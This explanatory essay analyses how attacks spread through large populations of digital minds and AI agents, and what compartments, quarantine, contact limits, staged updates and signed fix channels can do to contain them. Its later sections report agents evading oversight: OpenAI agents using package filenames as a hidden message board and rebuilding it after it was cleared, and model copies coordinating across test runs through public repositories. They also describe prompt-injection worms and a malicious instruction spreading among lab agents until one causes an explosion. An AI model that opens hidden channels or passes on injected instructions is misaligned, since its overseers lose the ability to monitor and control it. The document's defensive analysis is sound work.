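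Altering an existing copy can thus be much faster than installing a new one, because the hardware is already running and the attacker only has to send enough data to exploit a flaw or persuade the copy. Even replacing a thousandth of the template's weights would require sending only a gigabyte, which takes 0.8 seconds. Installing a new mind requires sending the whole file and having enough free memory and processing power to run it.

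One terabyte is only an example. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) points out that nobody knows how detailed a working brain simulation would have to be, so an emulation's template could be much larger. A 1,000-terabyte template would take more than nine days to send.

A large template can still spread quickly if many machines help distribute it. A single server sending one terabyte to each of a million machines in turn would take about 25 years. If every machine with the complete file passed it on, the number of machines with it would double every 800 seconds and reach a million in about 4.4 hours. Machines could also forward parts of the file before the rest arrived, which might cut the total to little more than 800 seconds. The network would then have to carry about 10 million gigabits per second, a million times the peak load of the simulated flash worm,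 so congestion would probably slow the transfer.

Template size also affects how long repairs take. An operator can pause an infected copy to stop it from spreading the attack, but replacing it from a distant template takes 13 minutes, even if the attack took only a fraction of a second. If a clean template is in local storage 100 times as fast as the network, the replacement takes eight seconds. If the infection is only in the copy's context, a reset may be enough.

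### Time for a faster mind

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy of emulated brains, or "ems", which typically run 1,000 times faster than a human brain. At that speed, a ten-minute outbreak would give an em about as much time to think as a human has in seven days.

The extra time helps defenders most when the attack requires no thinking. Slammer ran the same short program on every machine, so faster minds would not have made it spread faster. The minute or so between an alarm at 1% infection and 90% infection would have given a defender at 1,000 times human speed almost 17 subjective hours to study the worm and decide what to block. However, some parts of a response would still depend on people and data transfers. Waiting ten minutes for a person's approval would take a subjective week, and downloading a one-terabyte template would take nine subjective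 days.

Attackers gain as much as defenders from faster thinking when the attack spreads through messages that the copies have to process. If everything in the 115-second cycle that Zhang and colleagues timed ran 1,000 times faster, an agent could receive an attack and pass it on in 0.115 seconds. Defenders sped up by the same factor would have no more subjective time than before, and human supervisors would have a thousandth of the time. A worm that works out a new attack for each machine, like the one Guan and colleagues built, would also benefit from the speedup.

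Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. The hardware for one mind at 1,000 times human speed could therefore run 1,000 minds at human speed. In a ten-minute outbreak, the fast mind could spend a subjective week looking for the flaw the attack exploits, while the slower ones could each spend ten minutes checking different copies for infection.

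He also thinks ems could afford to save a backup at least every five subjective minutes, which is every 0.3 seconds for a mind at 1,000 times human speed. An operator could use these backups to undo an infection with little memory loss, but would have to know which ones predate the infection.

### When the Earth becomes large

Network delays feel longer to faster minds. At 1,000 times human speed, a reply from the far side of the Earth takes more than three subjective minutes. Hanson estimates that ems at this speed need to be within 15 km of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light covers 15 km and back in 0.1 milliseconds, which feels like 0.1 seconds to them, roughly a human reaction time. By the same standard, the distance would be 15 metres at a million times human speed.

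In the blog post *Henson On Ems*, Hanson discusses a proposal by Keith Henson, who expects digital minds to run far faster than human brains. Henson allows two subjective seconds for a reply, which limits the distance between speakers to 300 metres, and concludes that fast minds would split into separate cultures of about that size. In his article *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, Henson puts the wait for a reply from the other side of the Earth at three subjective days. Hanson objects that human cultures held together even when messages took weeks, so fast minds should also have important contacts over longer distances. An attack could spread through those contacts, since a message can infect its recipient even when replies are too slow for comfortable conversation.

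Distance would still affect how an outbreak spreads. At 1,000 times human speed, the 0.115-second cycle is only slightly longer than the time a signal takes to reach the far side of the Earth, so an attack would spread almost twice as fast within one building as between opposite sides of the planet. At a million times human speed, the cycle takes about 0.1 milliseconds, and the 48 rounds needed to go from one agent to a million in the estimate based on *Agent Smith* take less than 6 milliseconds. A signal in fibre covers only about 1,100 km in that time. An outbreak could therefore infect a million copies in one building before anything from it reached another continent, just as Slammer could have spread across the Earth before reaching Mars.

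Energy needs might prevent such a dense population of very fast minds. Henson assumes that each mind running at a million times human speed uses 20 kilowatts, so a million such minds would need 20 gigawatts, about the output of 20 large power stations. Real emulations could need much more. In most of Sandberg's simulated scenarios, the first emulations used significantly more energy than a biological brain, and in some they used more than the world's current electricity production.

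### Stolen computing time

Even a fast-moving attack has to break into the computers or persuade the minds running on them. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the risks of emulation depend closely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise international politics if computing time is easy to steal.

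They make a similar distinction about the computers that run emulations. If people can keep these computers secure, publishing the technology openly would make it safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous. They tentatively favour openness because they see some reasons to think the computers can be secure.

These conclusions don't include an estimate of how fast an attack would spread, so the following claims about outbreaks are inferences. Secure computers would protect copies from attacks on the machines they run on, but not from messages that persuade the mind. If computing time is easy to steal, an attack could speed up, because the attacker could run another copy on each captured machine. The attacker might also use 1,000 captured machines together to run one mind up to 1,000 times faster, if the brain's computation can run in parallel across that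 many. Defenders would then lose any advantage they had in thinking time.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. Slower processors should also slow attacks that depend on thinking. But Sandberg's model, which generated 100,000 scenarios, suggests that computing power might not be scarce even if emulation arrives early. In 56% of the scenarios, computing power was the last requirement to arrive, and running an emulation at first cost between a million and a billion dollars. In the others, emulation tended to arrive earlier and the last requirement was scanning or neuroscience, so there could be enough spare computing power to run many emulations, or very fast ones, from the start. The split is very uncertain, because the model relies on Sandberg's guesses and using another set of computing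 data reduced the 56% to 32%.

The order of discoveries could also affect how similar the copies are. If scanning is developed last, Sandberg expects that a few brains might serve as templates for many emulations. An attack that exploits a weakness in one of those minds would then work on a large share of the population.

Evidence from ordinary computers is mixed on whether defenders can keep attackers out. Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) reports that between 1998 and 2005 individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder. The main obstacle now is the need for what the paper calls an elite exploit, which takes control of widely used software and spreads without users doing anything.

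AI may be weakening that obstacle. Halstead and Righetti surveyed about 20 security experts and forecasters on when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such exploits within three months. The median expert predicted 2031 and the median forecaster 2029, but Halstead and Righetti consider both dates conservative given the rapid progress of 2026. They leave open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

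The survey also asked about giving trusted defenders a four-month head start with a new AI model before its general release. Most respondents expected this to reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months would be enough. A defender thinking at 1,000 times human speed would experience four months as more than 300 years. But an attacker who could steal enough computing time might think just as fast, and people would still need time to install the fixes.

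## What built-in isolation achieves and what it costs

An operator who runs many copies of a digital mind can add barriers that an open network lacks. Separating the copies into groups, called compartments, reduces the number of hosts an attack can reach. A limit on new partners lowers the contact rate. Staged updates send a new version to a few copies first, so fewer are exposed at once if the version is bad. Automatic quarantine cuts off infected copies without waiting for a person, which shortens the time they spend infectious.

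Compartments are of little use without quarantine. An infected copy may never recover on its own, so quarantine has to stop it from infecting others, as recovery does in a patchy natural population.

### A million copies in 100 compartments

Suppose a million copies are split equally among 100 compartments, and each infected compartment leaks the attack to one new compartment an hour until the operator's systems seal it. The between-group reproduction number, R*, is then the leak rate multiplied by the time it takes to seal an infected compartment.

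If containment takes 30 minutes, R* is 0.5. The first compartment infects half a compartment on average, which infects a quarter, and so on. The expected total is

1 + R* + R*² + … = 1/(1 − R*) = 2

Two compartments hold 20,000 copies, or 2% of the population. If leaks happen at random moments, the attack has a 61% chance of never leaving the first compartment and about a 1% chance of reaching more than ten compartments.

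If containment takes two hours, R* is 2 and the outbreak can take off. The share of compartments it eventually infects, z, then satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R*z)

The right-hand side is the chance that a compartment receives at least one leak when a share z of all compartments each send out R* leaks at random. When R* is 2, z is about 0.80, so the attack reaches about 800,000 copies unless it dies out early by chance. The probability of early die-out is about 20% if every containment takes exactly two hours, and higher if the times vary a lot.

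Both results assume that leaks are independent, occur at a constant average rate and go to random compartments. They also assume that time is counted from when a compartment becomes infected, that sealing it stops every leak, and that nobody reopens it while it is vulnerable. Every copy in an infected compartment counts as lost. The estimate of two compartments also assumes that nearly all the others are still uninfected, which is reasonable in such a small outbreak. The 80% is an average for a large number of compartments, so an outbreak among 100 could end several compartments above or below it.

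Independence is probably the least safe of these assumptions. If all 100 compartments use the same detector and it misses the attack, none of them will be sealed on time.

The deadline also depends on the attack's speed. An attack that leaks once a minute instead of once an hour must be contained within 30 seconds to keep R* at 0.5. Smaller compartments would limit the damage further. With 1,000 compartments of 1,000 copies and the same R*, the expected loss is 2,000 copies. But smaller compartments would probably have to exchange more with the outside to do the same work, which could raise the leak rate.

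### What containing Code Red would have required

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore and colleagues simulated how fast and widespread such a response would have to be on the real internet. Their worm resembled Code Red. It could infect 360,000 vulnerable machines and made ten guesses a second. They called a defence completely effective if, in 95% of outbreaks, the worm infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

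They first assumed that every machine took part in the defence. One method, blocking all traffic from the addresses of infected machines, worked if each address was blocked within 20 minutes of infection. The limit is 20 minutes because, by the formula for random guessing, an infected machine making ten guesses a second finds a victim about every 20 minutes. Blocking it sooner keeps R0 below 1, just as sealing a compartment within an hour keeps R* below 1 in the example above.

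Filtering traffic for the worm's own code gave defenders two hours to respond. A single description of the code is enough to block the worm's traffic from every infected machine, including those nobody has found yet. If the worm changes its code for each victim, filtering does no better than blocking addresses. AI agents often reword an attack as they pass it on, so an operator who filters messages for known wording might have to fall back on isolating infected copies, which allows less time.

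Faster worms leave less time to respond. At 100 guesses a second, keeping infections to 10% required a response within three minutes for address blocking and 18 minutes for filtering. At 1,000 guesses a second, filtering had to start within two minutes. Slammer guessed about four times as fast but had about a fifth as many targets, so its filtering deadline would have been similar.

Filtering every network was unrealistic, so Moore and colleagues also modeled partial coverage using a map of the internet. With a two-hour response, filters at the edges of 75% of customer networks still let the Code Red-like worm infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at just the 40 best-connected internet providers kept infections below 5%. Those providers carry other networks' traffic, and the top ten were on almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

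Even filters at the top 100 providers could not stop a worm making 100 guesses a second from infecting at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the filters reacted. They covered 98.9% of the paths between those machines, leaving a gap of 1.1%. (The paper attributes the failure to a gap of 0.3%, but its table gives that figure for paths between networks, not machines.) At 100 guesses a second, an infected machine on an unfiltered network would find about 28 victims an hour. If 1.1% of its attempts still got through, it would find about 0.3 an hour, enough for infections to double about every two hours.

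A company running a population of copies would have an advantage here, because it could put a filter on every link it owned, provided it knew about all of them.

Automatic quarantine can also seal off healthy compartments. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm for every 1,000 hours it watches a compartment. With 100 compartments, it would wrongly seal one about every ten hours, stopping 10,000 healthy copies each time. An attacker who learned what triggers the detector could cause these shutdowns deliberately. Quarantine that is fast enough to work therefore needs either a very accurate detector or a milder first response.

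### Limits on new contacts

Williamson's 2002 paper *Throttling Viruses* proposed delaying attacks by limiting how often a computer can connect to machines it hasn't contacted recently. This slows a fast worm, which tries as many different machines as it can, but has less effect on an ordinary computer, which mostly returns to the same few.

Twycross and Williamson built a version of this limit in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*. A computer could connect freely to the five machines it had contacted most recently. Requests to any other machine joined a queue, which released one destination a second. If the queue reached 100 requests, which probably meant a worm was running, the program blocked all new connections.

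A test worm that tried 20 new connections a second should fill the queue in just over five seconds, because the queue releases one connection each second. In the experiment, the program stopped the worm after 5.4 seconds, by which time five attempts had got out. It stopped Nimda, a real worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, and Slammer in 0.02 seconds. Users in early trials did not complain about slow connections, and in recorded office traffic the program never flagged legitimate activity as a worm.

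The limit stops a machine from spreading a worm but not from catching it, so protection depends on how many machines have the limit. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda among 16 vulnerable machines, varying how many had the limit and running the test ten times at each level. With no limits, the worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Limiting a quarter or half of the machines barely slowed it. With 75% limited, the worm reached only about half the machines in the same period and still hadn't reached them all after 70 minutes. With every machine limited, it didn't spread.

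A limit that slows connections but never blocks them is weaker. Moore and colleagues estimated that it could slow a worm up to tenfold if every machine used it, but the worm would still spread exponentially. Slammer would then need roughly 20 to 30 minutes to reach 90% of its targets, instead of two or three minutes, if congestion didn't slow it further.

A worm that made less than one new connection a second would never fill the queue. Attacks on AI agents could easily stay below that rate, since one cycle in the AgentWorm experiments took almost two minutes. The limit for copies would have to be based on how often they normally contact new partners. If each copy could approach only one new partner an hour and 40% of those contacts caused an infection, an attack would need about 40 hours to reach 90% of a million copies, ignoring spread between regular partners. The limit wouldn't slow messages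 between regular partners, so it would work best if groups of regular partners were small and mostly separate.

### Staged updates

Contact limits do nothing against a bad update, because it reaches each copy through a connection the copy is supposed to use. Releasing the update in stages, which CrowdStrike did not do with its faulty file of July 2024, can limit the damage. If a new template went to 10,000 of a million copies on the first day, 100,000 on the second and the rest on the third, a fault that disables copies within minutes would affect 1% of them.

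Rarer faults are harder to catch. If a fault makes one copy in 5,000 misbehave on the first day, the first group would contain two cases on average, but would have a 14% chance of containing none. A corrupted template that behaved normally until a set date would pass through every stage. The operator also needs to have kept a clean older template to go back to when a fault appears.

### Leaks between AI agents

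Isolation can fail without any attack on its barriers if the separated copies share something nobody thought of as a connection. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups in which developers run many AI agents in parallel on separate tests and the agents are not supposed to communicate.

In one setup, each test ran in its own container, a packaged environment meant to keep programs apart. But the containers shared a default network, and the researchers passed three newly generated markers between them using only the tools an agent would have. Switching off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer, and the container could still run programs. Another setup gave each test a separate network, and a direct attempt to read across it failed. Tests can also share resources other than a network. Some web-browsing tests used the same accounts, and one scoring system used a shared workspace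 where a later run could overwrite an earlier run's results.

These tests showed that information could travel, but not that agents would find the route on their own, and the container test involved no AI model. But real agents have found such routes. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) describes how OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident used filenames in a shared internal package manager as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. The UK AI Security Institute also found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model coordinating across separate test runs through public code repositories.

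Anderson argues that removing such groups will tend to leave the most persistent and best hidden ones. This prediction is based on a single case, but the case illustrates how deleting a message differs from closing the route it took.

An operator can partly answer this objection by testing the barriers, as Wu and colleagues did, instead of trusting that separate containers are isolated. Isolation also doesn't have to be perfect. In the compartment example, one leak an hour is tolerable if the response takes 30 minutes. The danger comes from routes that no detector monitors, because a compartment might keep leaking through them after the operator believes it is sealed.

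### The cost in cooperation

Isolating copies from each other also makes it harder for them to work together. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) treats the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination as fundamental to systems of interacting agents. In the best-known attempt to measure one of these trade-offs, *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven AI agents. They sent one agent a malicious instruction, which could spread in messages until an agent controlling a robot caused an explosion.

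The researchers compared four defences. Two were standing instructions, one to beware of suspicious messages and the other to also act against their spread. The other two, which they called vaccines, were false memories of receiving a malicious request. Agents given the passive vaccine remembered refusing the request, and those given the active vaccine also remembered warning the other agents. The researchers ran 180 simulations for each defence, across five OpenAI models. They separately tested how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

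| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to act against the spread | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents safer but much less cooperative. The most extreme case was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Telling it to act against the spread raised its safety from 80.6% to 100%, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. But with GPT-3.5, both kinds of instruction made explosions more common.

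The vaccines reduced explosions without measurably reducing cooperation, so the "tax" in the title isn't inevitable. But the standard errors, at two or three percentage points, are too large to establish that the active vaccine was safer than the instructions. Peigné and colleagues also used simple attacks on models that are now old, and they measured cooperation only roughly, by whether agents accepted odd requests.

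The experiment tested wary agents, not separated ones, so we can only infer how much compartments would disrupt work. That depends mostly on who works with whom. If a million copies chose partners at random and an operator then divided them into 100 equal compartments, 99% of their messages would cross a boundary. If the copies already worked mostly in stable teams, the operator could draw the boundaries around those teams and interrupt far fewer messages.

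Separation could also remove a defence, because the active vaccine encouraged agents to warn each other, and those warnings would need to cross the same boundaries as an attack. In the naming-game simulations, giving agents fewer links often made it easier for a small minority to overturn a shared convention. Compartments might therefore protect copies from a fast contagious message but leave them more open to gradual influence.

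Inspecting messages lets agents keep more contact than blocking them does. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes one system that verifies each agent's identity and lets an operator revoke it, and another that checks messages and tool use for leaked information. But according to the survey, nobody yet knows how to secure communication at scale and keep cooperation efficient without trusting the agents or tightly controlling their channels.

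### A separate channel for fixes

A barrier can also delay fixes, just as isolation kept resistance genes from reaching some of the Åland plantains. Fixes are already slow. Moore and colleagues report that during the Code Red outbreak, most machines took 16 days to get rid of the flaw, and thousands still had it six weeks later.

An operator could give each compartment a channel that carries fixes but no ordinary messages. The channel would run only from the update service to the copies and accept only files with a valid digital signature, which lets the recipient confirm who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. An infected copy couldn't write to this channel, so the attack couldn't use it to travel between compartments.

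Wu and colleagues built a similarly narrow channel for the AI agents in their benchmark. They ran each agent in a new container with no outside network. A relay passed the agent's requests to the AI model and added the login details outside the container, where the agent couldn't read them.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) restrict what can enter an agent's trusted memory. The worms they study require three steps: an agent saves text that an attacker has influenced, the text later re-enters the context the agent uses to make decisions, and the agent then does something risky, such as passing the text on. Their defence seals the configuration files that agents load automatically, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and limits risky actions after an agent has read outside material. They report that this defence blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated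 and still allowed ordinary work.

They also prove that no attack through stored files can complete the three steps if the system enforces the rules and tracks which text an attacker may have influenced. Tracking is probably the difficult part, since agents constantly summarise and rewrite what they read.

A channel for distributing fixes is a new dependency that all the compartments share. If an attacker stole the signing key, or altered a fix before it was signed, all 100 compartments would accept the attacker's version as genuine. If each compartment checked for updates at random moments, once an hour on average, 90% of them would be corrupted in about 2.3 hours, however low R* was. With a 30-minute quarantine, an attack that spread between the same compartments would be expected to corrupt 2% of them.

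Requiring two approvals for each fix would reduce this risk. If each reviewer approved one bad fix in 100, and their mistakes were independent, only one bad fix in 10,000 would pass both. Two copies of the same template would be a poor pair of reviewers because they would tend to miss the same things. Anderson similarly recommends that the AI systems monitoring other agents be different models, ideally from different families.

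The operator could also stage fixes by compartment, but this may be too slow during an active outbreak. If the operator sent a fix to ten compartments every half hour, the last ten would wait four and a half hours. With a two-hour quarantine, the number of infected compartments in the example doubles about every 52 minutes at first, so the attack could reach dozens of them before the fix did. With a 30-minute quarantine, the attack would probably have ended after infecting one or two compartments, and the operator would have time to test the fix properly before sending it to the rest.
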